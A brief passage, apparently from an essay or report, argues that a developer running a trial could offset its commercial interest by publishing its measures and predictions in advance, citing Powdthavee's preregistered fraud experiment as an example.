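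A developer is in the best position to run this trial, but it has a commercial interest in the result. It could reduce that problem by publishing its measures and predictions before the trial starts, as Powdthavee did for the fraud experiment. Most of Powdthavee's predictions were wrong, and readers can see that because the predictions were on record.
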